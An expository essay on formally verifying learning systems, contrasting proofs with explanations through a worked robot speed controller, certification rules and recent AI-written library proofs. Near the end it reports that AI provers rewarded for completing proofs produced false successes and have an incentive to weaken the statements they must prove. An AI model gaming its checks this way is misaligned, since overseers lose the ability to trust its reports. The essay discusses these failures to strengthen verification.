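# Proofs that a learning system obeys its constraints, and when such a proof explains its behaviour

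## Constraints, proofs and explanations

Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with mathematical proofs about programs. Its practitioners write down what a program must do, or must never do, and then try to prove that it complies on every input. As early as 1949, Alan Turing wrote a short paper proving that a routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes how Turing proved a small result about each instruction and then combined the results. Proofs about programs still work in much the same way.

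Researchers have since applied these methods to neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple switches. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside it, adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples. For most of what networks do, a theorem like Turing's is out of reach, because proving that a routine computes factorials requires a definition of the factorial, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi points out that one can still prove that a network has a particular desirable property, such as that changing a few pixels does not alter how it classifies a photograph, or that a robot in an industrial plant stays below a speed limit to keep workers safe.

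People who work beside such a robot usually want to know not only that it keeps to the limit but also why it behaves as it does, and they want reasons to rely on it that they can understand for themselves. It is much less clear whether a proof can also provide these, and people tend not to separate these issues in everyday talk of "proof" and "explanation".

### A robot near a person

Suppose that a robot moves about a workshop. A sensor measures the distance d from the robot to the nearest person, anywhere from 0 to 5 metres, and a very small trained network turns d into a speed v in metres per second:

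v = 0.5·ReLU(d − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(d − 3)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(2) is 2 and ReLU(−2) is 0. Practical networks contain thousands or millions of such units. This network has two, so the arithmetic can be done by hand.

A *constraint* is a condition that a system's outputs or actions must meet for every input in a stated range. The robot's constraint is that v never exceeds 1.2 while d is between 0 and 5. A *specification* consists of the constraints, written in a formal language, and the assumptions about the world under which they must hold. The robot's constraint is written formally as "for all d with 0 ≤ d ≤ 5, v(d) ≤ 1.2". The assumptions are that the sensor reads correctly and that the wheels turn at the speed the network commands. These assumptions are easy to forget because they are not in the formula.

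An engineer who wanted to know whether the controller obeys the constraint would probably begin by trying a few distances.

| d (metres) | ReLU(d − 1) | ReLU(d − 3) | v (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

### Testing and proof

The controller passes all five tests with a margin. A different controller, v = 0.5·ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 4), gives exactly the same speeds at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 metres, so the two look identical in the table. But at 4 metres it gives 1.5, and it breaks the limit everywhere between 3.4 and 4.6 metres, a range that none of the five tests covers.

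The distance d = 4 is a *counterexample* for the second controller. A counterexample is a specific input, or a specific run of a system, that breaks the constraint, and one is enough to refute the claim that the constraint holds. Passed tests prove the claim only if they cover every possible case. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence is therefore slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra knew a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying them all. If the robot's sensor reported distances in whole centimetres, there would be 501 possible readings, and a table of all 501 would be a proof. This method soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since even a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel allows about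 10 to the power 1,888 different inputs.

A *proof* is a finite argument that the specification holds, in which each step follows by fixed rules. It must cover even the inputs that nobody tested. The first controller obeys its constraint, and this can be proved in several quite different ways. There is no such proof for the second controller because it does not obey its constraint.

### Finding a proof and checking it

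According to *What Mathematical Logic Says about the Foundations of Mathematics* (2016), even a pupil starting high school can grasp that proofs are hard to find but that anybody who knows the concepts can check a given one. Most of the practical value of machine proof comes from this difference. The *prover* is whoever or whatever finds the proof, such as a mathematician, a search program or another neural network. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects the proof. Users must trust the checker, but they don't need to trust the prover, because a bad proof from a careless or malicious prover will fail the check.

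A prover may supply a full proof or something shorter. A *certificate* is data supplied with a result so that someone else can check it quickly, and a proof is one kind of certificate. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from graph theory. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and it is bipartite if one can colour every point red or blue so that each line joins a red point to a blue one. An ordinary program for this problem answers yes or no, and the user has to trust the answer. A certifying program also returns a certificate. If the answer is yes, it returns the colouring, which the checker verifies line by line. If the answer is no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate along a loop, which is impossible when the number of lines is odd, so no valid colouring exists.

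The user of this program needs to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but does not need to know that every graph without a colouring contains such a loop, or how the program found the loop. McConnell and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it permits the use of algorithms too complicated for the user to understand. It also means that a certificate can guarantee a result without explaining how the program works. A certificate for one graph does not guarantee that the program will be right about the next, whereas a proof of the robot's constraint covers all distances at once.

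How far one can rely on such arrangements depends on their soundness and completeness. *Soundness* means that false claims are not accepted or, in some systems, are accepted only with a stated small probability. *Completeness* means that true claims can be proved and will be accepted. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines both properties for a *verification tool*, a program that searches for a proof that a network meets its specification or for a counterexample. The tool is sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples genuine, and complete if for any network it produces one or the other in finite time. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A tool that always gave up would be sound because it would never approve a dangerous controller, and one that approved every controller would be complete because it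 would never miss a safe one. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that such tools may find no proof even when the specification is true, but that any proof they do find guarantees the specification holds. A failure to find a proof with such a tool is therefore not evidence that the robot is dangerous.

A verification tool whose method is sound on paper can still have a bug in its code. If one tool reports a proof and no other can find a counterexample, outsiders have no easy way to tell whether the report is right. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore provides networks with planted counterexamples that the usual searches tend to miss. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every problem in the version used in this yearly contest has a counterexample,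 so any tool that reports a proof on one of them probably has a bug. This is useful, but it is still testing, which, as Dijkstra remarked, can show that bugs are present but not that they are absent. Certificates can help because checkers are usually much simpler than the programs whose work they check. McConnell and colleagues argue that one may therefore be able to prove the checker correct even where a proof about the main program is hopeless.

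### Three questions to ask of a proof

An *explanation* is an account that lets a particular audience understand why the system behaves as it does, and so predict its behaviour in new cases. Nothing described so far involves such understanding. The audience belongs in the definition. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and arrives at a similar one: an explanation is information that helps a member of some target group understand the matter in question. The owner of a coffee machine and the person who repairs it, for example, belong to different groups. The paper also proposes that only "provably correct" information should count, because explanations built on false information are undesirable. But this settles by definition whether an explanation needs a proof behind it. It seems better to leave that open and treat correctness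 and intelligibility as separate virtues, as the paper's own list of requirements does.

Someone who receives a proof about a learning system can accordingly ask three questions:

1. Does the proof establish that the constraint holds?
2. Does it show why the constraint holds?
3. Does it convince the person who receives it?

Mathematicians tend to expect the first two to go together. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, credits proofs both with the highest degree of certainty and with "imparting understanding of why their conclusions are true". Writers on mathematical education have long been more cautious. In *Beyond Proving and Explaining*, Weber uses Gila Hanna and Reuben Hersh's distinction between proofs that convince and proofs that explain, where a convincing proof is one that an individual can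 use to verify the theorem. This definition combines the first and third questions, which does little harm as long as people check proofs themselves. When a machine does the checking, a proof can establish its conclusion without any individual having verified the theorem.

The history of the four-colour theorem shows that an argument can convince mathematicians and help explain a result without proving it. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that satisfied mathematicians for about ten years, until Percy Heawood noticed that some cases were missing from the last step. Kempe's argument still had some value as an explanation. Gonthier observes in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that the basic outline of the proof has not changed since.

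Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using computer programs that worked through roughly a billion cases. Some mathematicians doubted the result, because programs contain errors and because the part of the analysis done by hand was itself enormous. Others felt they still had not learned why four colours are enough. Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, shares this second complaint. The proof reduces all maps to 1,482 and checks these one by one, but Dowek thinks the fact that all 1,482 pass itself needs an explanation.

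Gonthier dealt with the doubts by writing out the whole argument for Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every logical step. To confirm that the result is the four-colour theorem, a reader has to read about 30 lines of definitions and some 200 more on the real numbers. Coq checks the other 60,000 or so lines. This is a strong answer to the first and third questions but does little to answer the second, because checking the steps, however strictly, doesn't make the theorem better understood. Robin Thomas, who had helped to produce a shorter computer proof in the 1990s, still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

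In a more recent case the explanation did arrive, but late. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that move points by polynomial formulas. If a map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, one can undo the map near any point, and the conjecture was that one can then undo it globally. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which came out of work by the AI system Claude Fable. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the announcement, so no one had to trust the AI system.

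The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), agreed that the check is extremely quick but wrote that the example, in its raw form, looks like "a massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Others later found an explanation: the map amounts to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same point. Tao still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric reason for one step, although a calculation in coordinates proves it.

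People can be convinced without a proof. *Why prove things?* (Runde, 2007) tells of a prince who rejected one proof of the Pythagorean theorem after another, then accepted the theorem as soon as his tutor gave his word of honour. Anyone who uses a machine relies to some extent on similar trust. A technician who has watched the workshop robot slow down a dozen times may trust it completely, on evidence no better than the table of five distances. If a sound checker has accepted a proof of the limit of 1.2 metres per second, the limit is secure, given the assumptions in the specification, but the technician may feel no safer and have no idea what the robot will do at 4 metres. An explanation that the second term cancels any further growth in the first beyond 3 metres, so that the speed levels off at 1 metre per second, would help more.

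## The requirement that a system prove its behaviour before explaining it

The technician in the workshop could use both a proof of the speed limit and an explanation of why the speed levels off. Some engineers hold that a system should be shown to work correctly before anyone believes what it reports about itself. Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues came close to this position in *Towards Self-Explaining Digital Systems* (2018). They assume that people will use a safety-critical system only if they are convinced that its designers got it right. A mathematical proof of correctness can help convince them, but such proofs are usually so complex that people must study them intensively before believing them. Drechsler and colleagues conclude that, besides having a proof, a system should be able to explain why and to what extent it works correctly, and when it may not.

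Drechsler and colleagues give the example of a factory robot whose two arms work beside a person building gearboxes. Sensors capture the worker's posture, software calculates a safety zone around the arms, and the arms stop if the worker enters it. A monitor displays the zones. They consider this only an element of self-explanation, because the robot cannot yet explain why an arm has stopped.

### Keeping the model after deployment

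Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language, turn them into a specification, build an executable model and derive the implementation from it. They verify each step, but discard the model once the product is in use. Drechsler and colleagues propose keeping an abstraction of the model on the device, because the full model with its proofs would be too large. In the abstraction, "motor turns forward with high speed" replaces the exact values of all the signals that drive the motor.

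The device can also finish its own verification. To do so, it needs the verification conditions, formulas whose truth guarantees that the implementation meets its specification. In the prototype, these become formulas with yes-or-no variables, and a program called a SAT solver checks whether any combination of values makes such a formula true. If no combination describes a violation, the constraint holds. However, each extra variable can double the solver's work.

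Many of these variables describe the device's configuration, which the manufacturer cannot know but which hardly changes after installation. A smart-home controller, for example, may connect light, temperature and presence sensors to lamps, heating or blinds in many ways, but any particular house uses only one. The device can therefore replace the configuration variables with constants. With one light sensor and one light controller, this reduced the possible states from 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) to 2⁹ (512). In more realistic applications, it reduced them from 2¹³⁰⁵⁶ to 2²⁸¹⁶. Some specifications that could not be proved in full generality at design time could then be proved on a realistic embedded computer, taking from less than a second to seven minutes.

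The resulting proof is weaker than a general one because it covers only one house, and an owner who rewires the controller needs a new proof. If verification continues after deployment, a device may be running before its proof exists. Drechsler and colleagues regard the extra time as a benefit, so their design does not strictly put proof first.

A separate layer of software produces the explanations. It observes events, each of which is an action at a particular time, and uses the abstract model to link them into chains of cause and effect. A user who wonders why an arm stopped could follow the chain back to a sensor reading and to the part of the specification that requires a stop. Because memory is limited, the layer sometimes has to cut old chains, keeping the state that led to an action but losing the history of how the system reached it. Users would see inputs and a simplified state,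 while designers could also see which modules or program steps were involved. Drechsler and colleagues insist that the explanations be consistent with the system, and suggest checking automatically that every observable action has an explanation. They only sketch this layer, and the figures above come from the verification prototype.

### Why a proof might have to come first

An explanation can fit every observation so far and still be wrong. An engineer who knew the workshop's second controller only from its five tests might program the robot to report that its speed levels off beyond 3 metres, when its speed exceeds the limit of 1.2 at 4 metres. The report would be a rationalisation, a plausible story about behaviour that has a different cause. An attempt to prove that the controller obeys the limit would have failed, and a complete verification tool would have found the fault.

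Designers of self-explaining systems do not always base the explanation on the system's computation. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, a review of 105 studies, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) suggest that it may sometimes be enough to capture a system's current state and anticipate its reasoning, without opening the "black box". Such an explanation is a guess about the reasoning, though it may be a good one. They also found that most designs remain conceptual and that the field has no standard way to evaluate them, so it is hard to know how often such guesses are right.

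Another argument is that "it did this because it obeyed rule R" can be true only if the system obeyed R, so evidence about whether it obeyed R bears directly on the explanation. If the second controller's robot reports at 4 metres that it chose its speed to obey the limit, the report is false, because the robot is breaking the limit.

This argument is correct but supports less than it seems to. The report concerns a single action, and one measurement can show whether the robot was within its limit at that moment. Only the claim that the robot always obeys needs a proof covering all distances. The word "because" also implies more than obedience. The first controller provably respects the limit of 1.2, but that number appears nowhere in the network, which would compute the same speeds if the workshop raised the limit to 2. "It is moving at 1 metre per second because of the limit" therefore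 misdescribes what the network computes, even though the proof that the controller obeys the limit is valid.

### Why a proof might not have to come first

A strict requirement would exclude explanations where people need them most. After an accident in which a robot broke its speed limit, nobody can prove that it kept to the limit, but investigators still want to know what happened, and a stored chain of causes could help them. Drechsler and colleagues themselves want systems to explain when they may not work correctly, which would be difficult if only correct systems could give explanations.

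A violation can also have a good explanation. At 4 metres, the first term of the second controller contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the second term contributes nothing because it acts only beyond 4 metres. The counterexample d = 4 shows that the controller violates the limit, and this short calculation explains why. Proofs are more useful for explaining why something is impossible. Drechsler and colleagues point out that one can check a solution that a solver finds, but it is harder to understand why a task has no solution, and a proof is a natural explanation in that case.

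It can be reasonable to believe a person's explanation without a proof. If a technician stops a machine and tells her colleagues that she smelled burning, they can consider her record, check whether her story fits the other evidence, and question her. This doesn't mean that engineers should accept the same standard for machines. Engineers can often record what a program does step by step, whereas the colleagues can't inspect the technician's reasoning. A newly installed controller also has no record of honest reports to rely on.

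### Which requirement survives

"Prove before explaining" can mean proving that the constraint holds or proving that the explanation is accurate. An explanation's accuracy is its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it matches what the system actually computes. The two workshop controllers show that a system can have either proof without the other.

| Controller | Proposed explanation | Limit of 1.2 holds | Explanation is accurate |
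|---|---|---|---|
| First | Beyond 3 metres the second term cancels further growth in the first | Yes | Yes |
| First | The network compares its speed with 1.2 and holds back | Yes | No |
| Second | The second term starts to act only beyond 4 metres, so the speed climbs to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Second | The speed levels off beyond 3 metres | No | No |

The strong form of the requirement is that we should not believe any explanation of a system until someone has proved that the system meets its constraints. This is too strict, because an explanation of a faulty controller can be accurate even though no one can prove that the controller meets its constraints. Such a proof also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, since a controller can be proved to stay within a speed limit while the explanation of how it does so is false.

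The narrower requirement that the evidence for an explanation match its content still holds. An explanation that the robot always obeys a rule needs a proof or some other method that covers every case, and even a proof is only as good as the specification. An explanation that a certain sensor reading made the robot stop needs a reliable connection to the computation that produced the stop. This connection matters just as much when the robot has misbehaved. The consistency that Drechsler and colleagues demand is a requirement of this kind and is probably the part of their proposal most worth keeping.

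Beyer and colleagues observe that explanations are useful because they simplify, and that a complete explanation would be a report of everything the system does. An explanation can be accurate and still leave out most of the system's behaviour, provided that what remains is true and the omissions do not mislead its audience. Engineers can ensure this with a formal proof of faithfulness, or by generating the explanation from the same rules and records that produced the decision.

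Trained networks make this harder. A verification tool can prove that a network obeys a speed limit without anyone understanding its weights, so a proof may well be available when an accurate explanation is not. Drechsler and colleagues treat the two problems as more alike than they are when they ask how anyone can prove or explain a network's behaviour if nobody can reconstruct why it works.

### Designs that verify decisions and then explain them

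Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, respond to this difficulty by restricting machine learning to narrow tasks such as classifying camera images. A belief-desire-intention agent makes the main decisions. This program stores its beliefs as logical statements, along with its long-term goals and the goals it is currently pursuing, and chooses among plans that people have written in advance. Because its rules are explicit, a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, can prove properties of its decisions. For agents written in the language Gwendolen, a model checker called AJPF examines the same code that the agent will run in operation.

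The worked example is a wheeled rover that measures radiation in a store of low-level nuclear waste while keeping a set distance from the steel drums. Suppose the rover detects an obstacle on its way to waypoint B and goes to waypoint C instead. All sensor information passes through the component that makes the decisions, so if an operator asks why the rover changed course, it can cite the obstacle and the rule against collisions. An inspector might also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The explaining software then has the agent evaluate an instruction to go there in a dry run and reports what blocked it. This answer has a much better basis than a guess about the agent's reasoning because it comes from the agent's own decision procedure.

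Both the proof and the explanation still depend on what the agent believes. AJPF can check, for example, that the agent will eventually *believe* it has reached its goal, but that belief could be wrong. Similarly, a rover that mistook a shadow for an obstacle could accurately explain why it turned away. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator an image of the supposed obstacle to check. They leave implementing the design to future work.

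Some systems already combine these features in part. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes DAISY, a proof-of-concept system for triage in hospital emergency departments. DAISY applies rules specified by clinicians to vital signs, demographic information, reported symptoms and anatomical information, then suggests possible diagnoses, investigations and treatments. A clinician makes the final judgement. The designers made the decision process open to both examination and verification, but DAISY has not yet been evaluated with real patients. The paper also presents a framework that rates dependability, the ability to perform a task without systematic errors, separately from explainability, which makes sense if a system can have one without the other.

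More recently, Dominik and Drechsler (2026) argued in *Behavior-Driven Explainability* that understanding how a system works builds trust more effectively than watching its behaviour or blindly relying on a formal proof, especially when the explanation comes from the system itself. They offer no measurements to support this claim, which only experiments with people can settle.

One method derives explanations from the specification. Developers describe each behaviour as a scenario with a starting state, a trigger and an expected outcome. For example, one scenario specifies that adding inputs a and b gives a + b. If someone asks why 5 and 10 gave 15, the system fills in the numbers and returns the scenario as the reason. The scenarios also serve as automated tests, but these check the implementation against the explanation only for the cases tested. The example has three test cases, none of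 which adds 5 and 10. If a faulty adder returned 14 for those inputs, the scenario would still supply a reason for 15.

An explanation drawn from a specification describes how the system should behave. Only a proof or a record of the actual run can show that it did behave that way. Dominik and Drechsler may be right that such explanations build more trust, but a proof accepted blindly from a sound checker can still be better evidence.

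### What certifiers ask for

Certification specialists have treated proof and explanation separately for some time. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from companies in aviation, rail, cars and other industries, lists explainability and verifiability as separate challenges. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar division in its guidance. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, EASA organises the guidance into trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and safety risk mitigation.

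EASA (2026) describes its expectations for assurance and explainability in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. For assurance, it asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions, including defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, monitoring and controls on the training data. For explainability, it asks for the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail suited to the context.

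EASA does not mention formal proof under either heading. A proof could be part of the evidence for assurance, but EASA neither requires one nor makes it a condition for giving explanations. It wants evidence in proportion to the risk. Its approach to AI-based tools resembles the division between prover and checker. A tool may need no qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified, but it needs qualification if people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without such verification.

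One reason not to simply extend the older rules is that AI development starts from data rather than requirements, which makes existing aviation software standards insufficient, as Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. The new rules are still being drafted. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will link them to existing aviation regulations. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released further draft guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations where the human user may not be present.

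Formal methods have traditionally been strongly recommended for certifying safety-related rail components, according to a talk by Pierre-Jean Meyer that Belle, Benedikt and colleagues summarise in *Logic and Neural Networks*, their report on a 2025 seminar. But current approaches do not transfer properly to AI functions, mainly because they require a lot of computation and formal specifications are difficult to write.

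One way around this is to verify a separate controller instead of the trained model. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes a study for the International Union of Railways in which a model proposes a result, such as that a track is free, and a controller checks it against rules about properties such as gauge and curvature. Safety then depends on the controller alone, so nobody has to justify the model's internal workings. But if the rules aren't good enough, a mistaken proposal with a plausible track shape might pass.

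Railway News' *ORR Launches Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026 UK Railways* reports that Britain's Office of Rail and Road will update its guidance on existing safety regulations rather than create a parallel set of rules for AI. Railway PRO's *The UK is laying the groundwork for AI in the rail sector* lists safety risks, authorisation, data use and possible controlled trials as subjects of the regulator's AI plan, but not explainability. Rail certification thus seems to rely mainly on evidence of safety, while EASA expects aviation companies to supply explanations as well.

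## Writing the constraint, and what a proof leaves uncovered

Certifiers and proof checkers both need a definite statement of what a system must do. Someone has to write that statement, usually starting from a rule in ordinary words such as "never endanger a person".

### From a rule to a formula

The workshop robot does not measure danger, so an engineer has to express the rule in quantities it does measure or control, which are the distance d to the nearest person and the robot's speed v. The existing speed limit, v ≤ 1.2, is the simplest translation, but it captures little of the rule, because a robot that drove into someone at 1.1 metres per second would satisfy it.

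A better version requires that the robot can always stop before it reaches the person. Suppose it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.5v metres while reacting and v²/2 metres while braking, so the constraint is

0.5v + v²/2 ≤ d

The first workshop controller meets this constraint at every distance. At 3 metres, for example, it drives at 1 metre per second and needs 1 metre to stop.

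This version assumes that the person stands still. Someone who walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.6 × (0.5 + v) metres before it stops, and the constraint becomes

0.5v + v²/2 + 1.6(0.5 + v) ≤ d, or v = 0

Without the exception for v = 0, a stationary robot would break the rule whenever someone came within 0.8 metres of it. Even with the exception, the controller now breaks the constraint at all distances from about 2.1 to 3.4 metres, although nobody has changed the network. At 3 metres, for example, the robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop. In that time the person walks 2.4 metres and the robot travels 1 metre, a total of 3.4 metres, so they collide while the robot is still moving. The formula still ignores a load that might fall off the robot.

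Some rules concern the order of events. Engineers often write these in linear-time temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" (G), "at the next step" (X) and "weak until" (W). Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, use it for a software library whose users must open a data stream before reading it and must not read it after closing it:

(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

In words, no read happens before the first open, and after any close no read happens until the next open. The same pattern expresses the rule that after an emergency stop the robot must not move until someone resets it: G(stop → X(¬move W reset)). Because W is the weak form of "until", the reset need never come, so a robot that stays still forever complies. Someone has to confirm that this is the intended rule, which assumes they can read the formula.

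### Five assumptions behind a proof

A proof that the controller meets its constraint protects people in the workshop only if five further things are true:

1. The formula captures what its writers meant.
2. The model of the world is right.
3. The sensors report truly.
4. The code that runs is the code that someone proved.
5. The checker works.

A small mistake in the formula can make a false claim provable. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a test of Kimina, an AI system that translates mathematics into formal statements. Researchers gave it the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). Kimina's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an "if" statement with an impossible premise is automatically true, so a checker would accept a proof of it. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a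 study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

Specifications of established software can be wrong too, and code that matches a faulty specification reproduces the fault. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two bugs in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for exchanging secret keys, in the verified cryptographic library libcrux. It also reported a bug in one of the library's correctness proofs. CE Labs had just written that nobody had found bugs in the verified code.

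The robot's world model includes the assumption that its wheels turn at the speed the network commands. On a downhill ramp, the robot might roll at 1.4 metres per second while the network commands 1.0. The theorem about v would still be true, but the robot would exceed its limit.

Sensor errors can be worse. If the sensor misses a person half a metre away and reports 5 metres, the controller commands a speed of 1 metre per second. The robot needs a metre to stop from that speed, so it hits the person. It is within its speed limit when it does, and the proof of the stopping constraint is still valid because it concerns the reported distance.

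The fourth assumption can fail when engineers prove something about a model of the program rather than the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers. The model kept old votes that the real code overwrites, so a theorem about the model need not hold for ZooKeeper. The assumption can also fail because the running code includes supporting software that the proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. The tests found a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the memory set aside for it) in Lean's runtime, which executes Lean programs and was outside the proof.

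Lean's checker has failed as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a bogus proof of the theorem, a few lines long, because of a bug that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The theorem is true, but the same bug may also let through a proof of a false one. Checking a proof with a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

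These failures show that the principle that users need not trust the prover holds only if the prover cannot alter the specification or exploit a fault in the checker. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that its prover produced several false successes. The remedy was to add automatic gates that reject any change that weakens the claim or adds to what users must trust. The gates block known cheats but cannot rule out new ones.

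### Cheap proofs of ordinary software

Engineers long reserved proofs of this kind for a few critical programs. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. To avoid writing specifications by hand, they used the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes.

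According to Lim and colleagues, their system combines the library and its harness into a single compiled program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It then automatically generates the theorem that this program never crashes. Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof, which the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. The system penalises patches that avoid crashes by removing useful behaviour, and it logs all patches for audit.

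The theorems cover 239 harnesses. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed internal checks, whatever the modelled operating system does. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). If the checker is sound, people need to review only the harness, the theorem, and the models of the processor and operating system.

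Claude found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that one of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. These bugs are useful results even to someone who doubts the specifications.

The guarantees for a "verified library" cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs, and only the library calls that the harness makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate the second limit with a small library that reads a stream in pieces. Its read function should never return more than the bytes that remain, but it compares each request with the length of the whole stream. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so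 it can be proved never to crash even though the library still has the bug.

In 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public, the fuzz harnesses use on average 22.1% of the available functions. Lim and colleagues had AI agents write broader harnesses that try any legal sequence of calls, which raised the average to 89.3%. Testing with these harnesses exposed new bugs. The broader harnesses are harder to prove crash-free because the proof must cover sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues have released these harnesses as open challenges.

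Google DeepMind proved much richer properties in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and a team of others produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of the processor.

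The properties include forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secret again after a break-in. Like all such results in cryptography, the proofs assume that certain basic operations are hard to break. A year earlier, *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by the verification company Cryspen, had described verification of the full Signal codebase as "still some distance away".

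EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the four-week project covered a small command-line program linked to libsignal, for conversations between two people, and left out key generation. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* says it also left out group chats, the phone apps and side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as timing. The team put two historical bugs back into the program and proved that each violated a security theorem, which is a good check that the specifications aren't so weak that any program would satisfy them.

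Both projects proved properties of compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but each result applies only to that compiled version. A proof about a program compiled for a RISC-V processor doesn't cover the version compiled for the x86 processor in an ordinary laptop. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what may be the first published proof to cover an x86 program running on Linux from end to end. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should name the properties that someone has verified instead of speaking of "formally verified software". That seems right, because such proofs are now common and few people have time to examine each specification.

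### Programs and the models that write them

An AI system can now write a program and prove that it meets its specification. Kleppmann hoped for this in *Prediction* (2025), preferring such proofs to human review of AI-written code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) applies the idea to security software. It treats the coding agent as unreliable and combines proofs with tests for faults that the proofs do not cover.

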